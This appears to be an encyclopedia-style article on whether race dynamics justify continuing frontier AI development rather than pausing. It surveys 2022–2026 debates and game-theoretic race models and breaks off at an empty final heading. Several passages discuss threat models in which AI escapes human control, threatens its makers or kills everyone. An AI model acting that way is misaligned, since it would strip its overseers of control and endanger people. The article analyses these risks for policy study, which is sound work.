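# Race dynamics arguments against pausing frontier AI development

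## The argument that a pause would only help rivals

The basic race dynamics argument against pausing frontier AI development is that if one developer or country stops, its rivals will carry on, leaving the world no safer and perhaps less safe. Chief executives of AI companies make this argument, and so do some writers who think advanced AI could kill everyone. Agreeing that the technology is dangerous therefore does not settle whether to pause, because the danger is also the starting point of the argument that careful people should keep building.

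Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building their successors. Companies train and run these models on very large stocks of specialised chips, whose capacity is usually called compute. A developer's lead is how far it is ahead of the next developer, measured in months of progress or in compute.

A pause is a halt in training more capable models, for a set time or until some condition holds. People can keep using existing models. Pacing means developing models more slowly than possible, without stopping. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, makes this distinction in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Under pacing, training continues, but companies take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators confirm that they have. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, uses the broader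 term "capability restraint" for the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it.

In a unilateral pause, one party stops regardless of what the others do, whereas in a coordinated pause each party stops on condition that the others stop too. The distinction matters because people often raise objections to unilateral pauses as if they applied to pausing in general.

### From the 2023 letter to the 2026 essays

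People were making the race argument before the best-known proposal for a pause. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, published in December 2022, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts reviewed the reasons she had heard for not even trying to slow AI down. The first was the essayist Scott Alexander's warning that caution would mostly slow the United States and its most careful companies, and leave the outcome to more reckless people.

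Three months later, on 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories, 31,810 by the Institute's count, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The labs were to use the time to develop shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts. The signatories wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include "all key actors", and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange a pause quickly. Because this pause would be coordinated, the objection that a lab pausing alone would lose its place does not answer the proposal.

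Looking back in September 2026, Amodei questioned what anyone would have done with the extra time, an objection that also had nothing to do with rivals. The models of 2023 could hardly act in the world or deceive anyone, and working on their alignment (getting them to do what people intend) seemed to him like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He no longer thinks this about current models, and wrote that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk.

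According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Anthropic called in June 2026 for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, and in July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international framework that could slow development. The signatories said that no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure".

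In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that people can build AI safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that people could not build AI safely. Only the first of his three reasons is a race argument, since the other two would apply even if Anthropic had no competitors.

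### Four claims inside the argument

The race argument contains four separate claims, and few people hold all of them equally firmly.

Replacement is the claim that rivals would make up whatever progress one developer gives up. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, the economics blogger Decker (2026) argues that if the leading companies paused now, the trailing ones would catch up, and companies would take on riskier strategies. The petition's signatories made a narrower point about what a lone lab would lose, and did not claim that the world would gain nothing.

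The worse-rival claim is that whoever won instead would be less careful or more authoritarian. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes at length Amodei's fullest statement of this claim, which is about China. He argues that projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would run the alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent, and that even if they avoided those dangers, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Alexander's 2022 warning is the same argument applied to companies within one country.

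The third claim is that a developer who is ahead can slow down near the danger point and spend its lead on safety work. Alexander defended a version of this in the autumn of 2026, in a post against what he called SURA, "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes his definition of SURA as the view that safety-minded companies, their employees and whole countries should stop whether or not they expect others to keep racing. If a global pause fails, Alexander's fallback is "Plan C", which Vitalik Buterin (2026) summarises in *Contra Scott on SURA*. Under this plan, the careful companies race and widen their lead. On the brink of dangerous superintelligence, they agree to pause among themselves and put all their effort into making one AI safe, then release it just before the others catch up. According to Bauschard,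 Amodei uses the same reasoning to conclude that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over Chinese projects.

The unenforceability argument is that no agreement to pause would hold. Grace reported in 2022 that Alexander also raised this objection, on the grounds that coordinating the whole world looks wildly difficult and some countries are large, frightening and hard to talk to. Amodei and Alexander have both since taken softer positions. In his September essay, Amodei asks democracies to seek coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance. Alexander now calls a mutual pause among governments his first choice, in a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), though Mowshowitz says Alexander expects that it probably won't happen.

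The argument depends on the claim that a pause could not be enforced more than the brief statement of that claim suggests. The other claims are that someone else would do the work a paused developer gave up, that a worse rival would take the lead, and that a leading developer could later use its lead to spend time on safety. All three are objections to stopping alone. They would not apply to the 2023 proposal if an agreement could bind every serious competitor.

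The claim that rivals would replace any work the leader gives up conflicts with the claim that the leader has a lead it can use to slow down. If rivals can promptly make up that work, the leader has no such lead, whereas a long lead would let it stop for a good while before anyone overtook it.

### The case for stopping

Opponents of the race argument tend to begin by questioning what there is to win. Grace wrote in a 2023 essay for Time that a party can get ahead and win in a classic arms race, but in AI the winner may be the AI itself. She compared the AI race to a crowd standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore, where one person decides to sprint because he thinks he will do it more carefully than someone else would.

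Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, take this reasoning to its limit in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, whoever built it. If so, it makes no difference whether a worse rival gets there first. Yudkowsky declined to sign the 2023 letter because he thought six months was far too short. He and Soares want a worldwide ban, not just restraint by one company, and they want states to enforce it as seriously as limits on nuclear weapons, if necessary by force against a rogue data centre. Their conclusion depends on the premise that superintelligence would kill everyone, which Amodei rejects outright. For anyone whose estimate of the risk falls between theirs and his, both who wins and how fast everyone moves matter.

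Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he finds a contradiction in Amodei's essay, because Amodei warns that AI systems may escape human control, yet assumes they would obey the state when he discusses China. Bauschard also asks what China would lead in, by how much and for how long, since a better model does not by itself mine minerals or build drones. And he worries that an overwhelming American lead might convince Chinese leaders that they were running out of time, and that they would act against Taiwan while they still could.

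Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects that anyone can claim that their rivals are worse. He sees little practical difference between Alexander's anxious version of the claim and the openly jingoistic one, since in both we are the good guys and so should accelerate. He would rather people act in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted that way. Racing whenever one distrusts the competition fails that test badly, because the competition can do the same. In the reply that Pace quotes, Alexander answers that his second choice, after a mutual pause, is a pause among the most safety-minded companies, though he accepts that they might fail to arrange it.

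A more practical objection to building a lead and then using it for safety work is that the lead may be too short. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous critic CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic to reach the critical point less than a month ahead of its rivals. Grace argues that it does no good for careful people to win if they then have no way to make AI safe.

Grace answers the objection that a pause would be unenforceable by arguing that coordination need not mean a treaty that every party wants to break. People avoid eating sand without being inspected, because they know what sand is. If building a certain kind of AI is bad for whoever builds it, spreading good information could do much to prevent it. The comparison is weak because AI companies, unlike people who eat sand, have profited from each step towards the danger. Grace gives better examples of restraint where there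 is something to gain, such as human trials of strep A vaccines, which American regulators banned from the 1970s to the 2000s although the disease killed some 500,000 people a year. She also asks who "we" are supposed to be, since if only fear of China stops the US government from accepting limits, China is in an excellent position to propose them.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström goes furthest in defending a decision to stop alone. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he returns to his earlier image of a car doing 90 km/h through thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. He first interpreted Amodei's pacing as braking to 50 km/h, but revised that to 85 after the second essay. He argues that the driver should stop, and that anyone on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay or avoid it.

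A unilateral pause can also be conditional. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that one company stop its capability research, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume training if nobody follows. The company would risk some of its lead for the chance of starting a wider pause. It would also have to judge from ambiguous signs whether others were following, and Irving concedes that companies seldom act on such evidence.

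### Explaining the race and excusing it

Competition explains much of what AI companies do. Axios describes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, and points out that roughly 40% of the stock market now depends on expectations about AI. An executive who cites such pressures may well be explaining the company's behaviour accurately, but that does not make the behaviour right. Treating an explanation as a justification is a common mistake, and it is the subject of *Confusing an Explanation for an Excuse* (2018), a chapter in a handbook of bad arguments.

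Competition may explain why AI companies race, but justifying the race takes two further steps. The first is to show that racing benefits the companies themselves. Grace argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) that the fact that many companies are racing does not prove this, just as a hall full of people playing fierce chess is not a chess tournament if the prizes are for checkers. Cities may compete to drag wooden horses through their gates without knowing what is inside. The second step is to show that racing leaves the world better off. Grace wrote in *Time* that it may not matter much to most people whether Meta beats Microsoft, though it matters a lot to their investors. For this second step, the race argument relies on the claim that if one company stops, others will develop the technology anyway.

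The British philosopher Jonathan Glover criticized the excuse that someone else would do the work anyway in his paper "It makes no difference whether or not I do it" (1975, Polish translation 2003). His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons, wishes the research did not exist, and says, correctly, that somebody else would take the job. Glover's first worry is that this reasoning would excuse too much, since there is also always another applicant for the job of hired killer or chief torturer.

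Glover separates "my act makes no difference" from "my act makes only a tiny difference". To counter the second claim, he imagines a hundred armed bandits who raid a village and each eat one villager's lunch. The next week, troubled by conscience, each bandit instead takes a single bean from each of a hundred plates. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, yet the lunches are gone, and Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm. A student quoted in Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2019), a set of class notes on the paper, objected that a share can be real and still too small to make anyone's act wrong. That objection may hold for Los Angeles motorists, but it helps frontier developers less, since there are only a handful of them.

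The claim that a pause makes no difference at all holds only if rivals make up all the progress that the pausing developer forgoes. If a developer forgoes an amount of progress *P* and rivals make up a share *r* of it, the pause removes (1 − *r*)*P*. For example, if *r* is 0.8, a developer that gives up ten months of progress leaves the frontier two months further back than it would have been.

For a leader, *r* depends on the length of the pause. If the leader is *L* months ahead and its rivals continue at their old speed, nobody advances the frontier until they catch up, so *r* is zero for a pause of up to *L* months. In a longer pause of *T* months, rivals make up *T* − *L* months of the lost progress, so *r* = 1 − *L*/*T*. For example, a company three months ahead that pauses for six has an *r* of 0.5 and sets the frontier back by three months, the length of its lead. A company that was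 never in front has an *r* of 1 from the first day, at least as far as the frontier is concerned.

Rivals may change speed in response to a pause. If they hire the idle staff and take over the customers, *r* rises, and if it exceeds 1, pausing alone backfires. If they slow down because they feel less pressure, *r* falls, and if they stop as well, it can drop below zero. Glover calls such self-reinforcing effects "spirals" and gives the example of a run on a currency, where each seller weakens the confidence of the rest. He thinks people undervalue spirals. Irving's conditional pause relies on one starting, though Glover admits that nobody can say in advance where one will start.

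Replacement, then, can make a lone pause useless. For the pause to be harmful when *r* is 1 or less, the rival's progress must be more dangerous than one's own, by a margin that depends on *r*. Suppose each unit of one's own progress carries danger *a* and each unit of the rival's carries danger *b*. Stopping removes *aP* of danger and adds *brP*, so it does net harm only if *b*/*a* is greater than 1/*r*. If *r* is 0.8, the rival's progress must be more than 1.25 times as dangerous as one's own; if *r* is 0.5, it must be more than twice as dangerous. In his passage on China, Amodei gives reasons to think *b* exceeds *a* but does not estimate by how much. This calculation is crude because it assumes that danger builds up evenly. If the danger sits at a threshold, a pause gives more time before somebody crosses it, and the rival's carelessness matters most at the crossing.

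Glover adds effects that no such sum includes. The scientist who refuses can do something useful instead, may change colleagues' opinion of the work, and can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. But he does not think these effects always outweigh the case for taking the job. It might be better overall for an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects to take it. He also thinks little of refusing simply to keep one's hands clean, a stance he names after Solzhenitsyn, who would let the lie come into the world but not through him. Such a refusal may harm other people. That counts against Häggström's word "unconditionally" if *r* is 1 and the rival is worse. At any *r* below 1, a lone stop still causes some delay, which is what Häggström asks for.

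Different kinds of evidence bear on each claim. The replacement claim depends on how far behind the followers are and how they react when a leader slows, so the relevant evidence includes measurements of the lead, formal models, and experiments in which people play racing games. The worse-rival claim depends on how well companies and governments, including one's own, keep their safety promises and how candidly they report accidents. Whether developers can use a lead to slow down for safety depends on how long the lead is and whether developers who had one have ever given up any of it for that purpose. The unenforceability claim depends on inspection and diplomacy, and the relevant evidence includes past moratoria, technical work on detecting hidden training runs, and what the United States and China have managed to agree on.

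## Formal models of a technology race

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when a developer or state does better by racing, whatever its rivals do. This depends mostly on how dangerous racing is compared with how bad it would be to lose.

### How the risk changes the game

In a simple model, two countries each decide whether to pause or race towards a much more powerful AI. Each values its own safe win at 100, the rival's safe win at 20, a joint pause at 70 and a catastrophe at −100. These payoffs are invented for illustration. If only one country races, it wins unless there is a catastrophe, which has probability *p*₁. If both race, they are equally likely to win, and catastrophe has probability *p*₂, which is probably higher than *p*₁ because both are hurrying.

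A country that races alone expects a payoff of 100(1 − *p*₁) − 100*p*₁ = 100 − 200*p*₁. A country that pauses while its rival races expects 20 − 120*p*₁. If both race, each expects 60 − 160*p*₂, since 60 is the average of the payoffs for winning (100) and losing (20). Each of three pairs of values for *p*₁ and *p*₂ gives a different game.

| *p*₁ | *p*₂ | Both pause | Race alone | Pause alone | Both race | Game |
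|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 70 | 80 | 8 | 28 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 70 | 40 | −16 | −4 | Assurance game |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 70 | 40 | −16 | −36 | Pausing is always better |

When the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.2, a country does better by racing whether the other pauses (80 against 70) or races (28 against 8). Both therefore race and get 28, although each would get 70 if both paused. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which is the usual assumption in the race argument.

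At 0.3 and 0.4, racing alone is worth only 40, compared with 70 for pausing together, so a country that expects its rival to pause will pause too. If it expects its rival to race, it will still race, because −4 is better than −16. This is an assurance game, or stag hunt, with two stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what each side expects of the other. A country that puts the chance of its rival pausing at *q* expects 70*q* − 16(1 − *q*) from pausing and 40*q* − 4(1 − *q*) from racing, so pausing is better once *q* is above 2/7, or about 29%.

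If joining the race raises the chance of catastrophe from 0.3 to 0.6, a country does better to hold back even if its rival goes ahead, so a unilateral pause is in its own interest.

With these payoffs, a country gains by racing alone when *p*₁ is below 0.15, and by joining a rival's race when *p*₂ is below 0.25 + 0.75*p*₁. When *p*₁ is 0.1 and *p*₂ is 0.4, the result is a game of chicken. Each country would like to race alone but would back off if it were sure that the other was racing, so each has a reason to announce that it will never stop.

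Racing alone is also more tempting when the joint pause is worth less. If the pause were worth 50, say because it delayed new medicines, racing alone would stay tempting until *p*₁ reached 0.25. A prisoner's dilemma is therefore more likely if AI would bring the great benefits that Amodei expects.

Axios compared the AI race to a prisoner's dilemma because everyone may be safer if all slow down together, but anyone who slows down alone risks defeat. Both points are also true of the assurance game. The two games differ in whether a company or country would keep racing if it knew that everyone else had stopped.

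### How much safety a lead can buy

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which racing teams also choose how careful to be. Many later papers extend it. Each team has a capability *c* and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

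Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can accept defeat, which is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to it. Or it can cut its own safety to just below *s* − *d*, which puts its score just in front, for an expected payoff of almost *s* − *d*. The second option is better if *s* − *d* is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, that is, if *s* is greater than *d*/*e*. The leader therefore chooses *d*/*e*, the highest safety level that doesn't provoke the follower, or 1 if *d*/*e* is more than 1. It has no reason to go lower, because it is winning anyway.

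A follower can erase a lead of 0.2 by being 0.2 less careful than the leader. With that lead, if *e* is 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 0.8. The chance of disaster falls to 0.6 if *e* is 0.5 and to zero if *e* is 0.2. The lead is the same in all three cases, so the difference in risk comes only from the teams' feelings about each other.

Amodei's view that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead holds exactly in the model at *e* = 1, where safety equals the lead, *d*. At *e* = 0.5 the leader can maintain twice as much safety as its lead, because a follower that minds losing less is less willing to take risks. A leader that persuades its rival that losing would be intolerable therefore reduces how much safety it can maintain.

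The model has no pause in it, since somebody always builds the AI. It therefore says more about pacing than about stopping.

### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also asked what happens when teams know less. They assumed that each team's capability falls at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, where a larger *µ* means that skill counts for more and corner-cutting for less. They then worked out the risk for teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

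| Teams | *e* | *µ* | Know nobody's | Know own only | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |

Ignorance is safest in every case, because a team that doesn't know where it stands gains little by cutting corners and would bear the extra risk even when it would have won anyway. With full knowledge, the danger comes from close races, because a leader that sees a rival right behind it drops its precautions. When teams know only their own capability, the strong ones feel secure and stay careful, so a reckless winner emerges only if all the teams are weak. That is less likely than two teams being close, at least when skill matters a good deal. When skill matters less and enmity is lower, as in the last row, full knowledge is safer than teams knowing only their own capability.

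In Armstrong and colleagues' model, going from two teams to five raises the risk sharply. They recommend merging teams and building trust between them, though they admit that secrecy, which their result seems to support, would make trust harder to build.

Their result about information depends on the assumption that the team with the best score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) added luck, so that a better score only raises the chance of winning, by an amount that depends on how "decisive" the race is. They found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, since there is little point in cutting corners if luck will determine the winner. They also found that open information is more dangerous than private information only in highly decisive races. In one of their examples, with enmity at 0.9, open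 information becomes the more dangerous of the two once the race is decisive enough that a performance lead of 0.2 wins about 77% of the time. Below that level, openness makes the race safer, because countries that discover they are far apart compete less hard.

Deciding which of these cases fits AI takes judgement. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness where a new technology iterates on an existing one, and today's AI models are largely built on earlier ones. If decisiveness is high for AI, publishing exactly how close two developers are could make them less careful, unless they also agree to hold back.

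The paper illustrates these effects with Cold War cases. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American planners, who did not know the real numbers, believed they were far behind and built quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and learned that the Soviet Union had 4. The Sputnik launch, also in 1957, was a public demonstration in a close race, and the first American satellite followed within four months. These examples are suggestive at best. The paper gives one for each combination of a large or small gap with public or private information, and the two described here show how fast countries built, not how much safety they gave up.

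The atomic bomb is a better example. Physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, worried that a test might ignite the atmosphere. They went ahead partly because they thought Germany might build a bomb first. Albert Einstein later said that had he known the Germans would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb." One side's belief that it has a rival can be enough to drive a race, even if the rival isn't really competing.

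### Desperate followers and safer technology

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a longer lead always makes the race safer. This supports the plan Alexander defends, in which careful companies widen their lead and use it up near the end. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race that unfolds over time and reaches a less reassuring result. In its model, two states gradually learn about a technology. In each period, a state can wait, use a weaker version it understands well, or use the most powerful version it can build, which makes it more likely to win but also makes a shared disaster more likely.

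A follower is most dangerous when it is behind but still close enough to compete. One that is hopelessly behind gives up, and one that has caught up can wait, since it may soon be able to win safely. But if a follower in between badly wants to avoid losing and its inferior technology has a decent chance of working, its best move is to gamble on that technology now. The leader may then rush as well, to finish before the follower causes a disaster. Stafford and colleagues compare this to the end of a running race, where runners who are somewhat behind have the most reason to take a shortcut.

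In this model, widening a lead over a hostile rival improves safety only if the rival ends up so far behind that it stops trying. A lead of a few months over a capable competitor might reduce safety. How long leads in AI actually are is an empirical question.

The same paper shows how safety research can backfire. Making a technology safer reduces the risk of each use but also makes people more willing to use it. In one numerical example with fairly low enmity, both sides can hold off at first if using their most powerful version has more than about a 20% chance of causing disaster. Once that chance falls below about 17%, both use it at every stage, and the overall risk of disaster jumps. Further safety improvements then reduce the overall risk, because both sides are already taking all the risks they can.

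This effect complicates the case for a careful developer to race so that it can do safety research and share it, because sharing can draw in rivals that had held back for fear of an accident. This concern carries little weight if everyone is already deploying their best systems as fast as they can, in which case sharing reduces the risk in the model. Unlike sharing, lower enmity does not increase the risk at any setting of the model.

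Emery-Xu and colleagues add another reason to worry about whoever is behind. If the eventual loser also runs dangerous tests during the race, it could cause a disaster before anyone wins, however careful the eventual winner is. Each side then benefits less from its own caution, so it takes less care.

### When unsafe development spreads

Developers may copy whoever is doing well instead of calculating their best move. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates a population of 100 developers who imitate their more successful peers. Safe developers pay for precautions and move at speed 1. Unsafe developers move at a higher speed *s*, but with probability *p* they lose everything they have gained.

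When the final prize is close and large, two safe competitors share it, while two unsafe ones reach it *s* times as fast but lose it with probability *p*. The unsafe pair's gains over time are therefore *s*(1 − *p*) times as large, so universal safety is better for the group when *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*. But safety spreads by imitation only if *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), because an unsafe developer wins the whole prize against a safe competitor and half of it against an unsafe one, while a safe developer wins half against another safe one and nothing against an unsafe one.

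In Han and colleagues' model, the outcome depends on the probability that cutting corners causes a disaster. If cutting corners makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, developers choose safety without regulation when that probability is above 0.78. Between 0.33 and 0.78, they would all be better off developing safely, but unsafe development takes over, so rules are needed. Below 0.33, Han and colleagues conclude that unsafe development is best for everyone and that regulation would do harm.

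The conclusion about risks below 0.33 does not apply to catastrophic AI. In this model, a developer can lose no more than its winnings. Han and colleagues show that the results for a close prize still hold if competitors share the damage, but the model includes no payoff for the public. Few people outside the industry would accept a 30% chance of disaster to get a product finished sooner. The finding of a wide middle range does still apply. In that range, the danger is large enough to make everyone want safety but too small to make safe behavior spread. The range grows with more than two teams, because a single unsafe team can win the race.

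If the prize is far off, steady income matters more than the final win, safe developers do better, and the chance of getting caught cutting corners becomes important. Where the risk is small, developers can even be more cautious than is good for them as a group. How long developers expect the race to last therefore affects how they behave, and announcing that the finish is near can itself make the race more dangerous.

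### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that anyone who accepts the usual reasons for racing should want to avoid a race. They borrow two assumptions from supporters of an American project to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. One is that whoever builds it first gains a decisive military advantage, which must include the power to defeat a nuclear deterrent. The other is that states understand this and care most about their own survival.

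Three dangers follow from these assumptions. First, a rival that expects to lose its deterrent has reason to attack the project before it is finished, for example by bombing its data centres or sabotaging them with cyberattacks. Second, a system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its makers' survival if they lost control of it, and the rapid progress needed for a decisive advantage would leave little time to learn how to control it. Third, if the system were controlled, the few people in charge of it would have the same overwhelming power over their own country, and they might use it to end the democracy that the race was meant to protect.

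On this view, each state prefers mutual restraint to building superintelligence alone, so the game is an assurance game, which Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma. In their example, two states that cooperate get 10 each, and two that defect get 1 each. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. They conclude that inspection could be good enough even if it were far from perfect.

With those payoffs, inspection could be very imperfect, since a state does better by cooperating once it puts the chance that the other is cooperating above one in nine. But another example in the same paper requires much more reliable inspection. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it does not build, it sees a 20% chance that China will, which it considers as bad as losing control itself, whether or not China keeps control. The United States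 then builds. An agreement would change that decision only if it brought the 20% below 10%, so the United States would need to be more than 90% sure that China was holding back. How good inspection must be therefore depends heavily on how much a state fears domination compared with its own accidents.

That comparison also shows a weakness in the assumption about survival. A state that considers domination by a rival as bad as extinction has an enmity of 1 in Armstrong and colleagues' model, the level that produces the most reckless race if one occurs. Such a state may sincerely want an agreement and still be very dangerous without one.

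The argument works best against people who hold both assumptions. Someone who expects AI to bring gradual economic and military gains can reject the idea of a decisive advantage and still want to stay ahead. On that view, the risks of war and loss of control are smaller, so restraint has less benefit. But falling behind would also do less harm, which makes the race much less urgent.

### Models from 2025 and 2026

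*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) gives a condition for telling which kind of game applies, whereas Katzke and Futerman argue for one kind. The report, written for the American research organisation RAND, concerns AI that could replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. In its model, two countries each choose between a baseline speed and an accelerated one. The first to finish gets *A* and the other gets *B*, but if either accelerates, both payoffs fall by *c*. If a country keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates, its chance of finishing first drops from 0.5 to *x*.

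A country that accelerates against a rival at the baseline speed therefore gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If this gain is more than the shared cost *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and if it is less, they are in a coordination game with the same structure as the assurance game. If *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.25, the gain is 20, and the two countries can agree to hold back only if they think the shared cost is greater than 20.

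In this model, as in the one by Armstrong and colleagues, nobody can stop, because one country always finishes. The danger is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so once a rival has accelerated, it can never make sense to hold back alone. Abraham and colleagues list this among their simplifications. In the invented game at the start of this section, holding back alone became the best choice because a second racer raised the risk from 0.3 to 0.6.

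They also let the race run over many rounds, with a probability *p* in each round that nobody finishes. Countries earn returns from ordinary AI products in the meantime, and if restraint earns more than accelerating in those rounds, the extra returns can outweigh the temptation to accelerate. Suppose the temptation, after subtracting *c*, is worth 10, and restraint earns 2 more per round. Restraint is then stable when *p* is 0.9 but not when it is 0.8. An agreement could hold for years and break down as the finish approached. It could also fail from the start, because companies that release better models sooner currently seem to earn more. The threat that one defection will end all future restraint makes cooperation easier, but only if countries can detect the defection.

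Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model a moratorium on superintelligence in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* Two of the seven authors hold positions at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure loosely based on surveys of researchers. If the two states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything and luck plays a small part, their formulas imply that both states race when catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning safely is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in an assurance game, where each prefers to pause only if the other does, and above 8.9 each pauses regardless of the other. When luck plays a larger part, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2.

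These thresholds are low for an event that could include human extinction, but they assume that the two states are equally matched. If one state has a 73% chance of winning when both make the same choice, the leader is willing to join a mutual pause once the cost reaches 0.4, while the follower is unwilling until it reaches 2.8. With a larger gap, the leader may pause while the follower races to overtake it, an outcome that Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion".

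The follower is harder to persuade because, in the model, if both states pause, the technology still arrives safely in the end and the leader will probably be the one to have it. This gives the follower little reason to agree to a pause, so in practice a treaty would have to cover what happens afterward. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, study one such arrangement, in which the leader shares technical knowledge and the follower gives up one kind of technology in return. They find that when the rewards of being first are high, this pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the two states is in a middle range.

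*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also for RAND, finds that accounting for existential and systemic risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

### Which game describes AI?

Much of the public dispute is about how high the risk of losing control of AI must be before racing alone stops being attractive. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong post by a philosophy teacher, gives a formula for this threshold. If winning is worth *W*, losing control is worth −*D*, and a joint pause is worth zero, racing against a rival that has paused is attractive only while the risk is below *W*/(*W* + *D*). The threshold is 50% if losing control is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is ninety-nine times as bad.

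The post replies to the commentator Hunter Ash, who wrote that deterrence could not work for AI unless the chance of doom was "well north of 50%". Ash argued that a country can own nuclear weapons without firing them, whereas building a superintelligence is the same act as using it, and that there is no way to retaliate if a rival secretly builds one that works. The post also quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who argued in 2024 that any treaty would be unstable because one side could too easily break out of it and race ahead.

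The post is right that being cheated does not by itself create a prisoner's dilemma, and how bad it is to lose does not enter the formula. But it does affect how much trust a pause requires, and here the post is too optimistic. Suppose losing the race is as bad as winning is good, as the post assumes, and losing control of AI is nine times as bad as losing the race. A country facing a 10% risk of losing control would then pause only if it were certain that its rival would pause too. At a 20% risk it would need to be 44% sure, and at 50% only 11% sure. Just above a 10% risk, an agreement is therefore possible in theory, but any doubt about the rival would prevent it. Ash and Aschenbrenner describe that doubt, which verification could address.

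The formula is still a problem for some people who make the race argument. According to the post, Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more. Someone who agrees and thinks losing control would be more than nine times as bad as winning would be good should prefer a joint pause to racing alone. That person can still argue that rivals will not stop, or that nobody could check whether they had, but cannot argue that it would be best to continue even if everyone else had stopped. Alexander, whose first choice is a mutual pause, already reasons this way.

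One reader objected that winning might be worth much more than the post assumes, because fast progress could give a powerful person the chance of a vastly longer life. That may be true and would raise the limit for such individuals, but it is a poor reason for a government to take the same gamble on behalf of people who did not choose it.

For people who put the risk of catastrophe at 1% or less, the prisoner's dilemma may well be the right description of the race, unless they think catastrophe is about a hundred times as bad as winning is good. The disagreement over which game describes the race is therefore largely a disagreement about the danger, and people who call the race a prisoner's dilemma implicitly assume that the danger is low.

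### Models and real decisions

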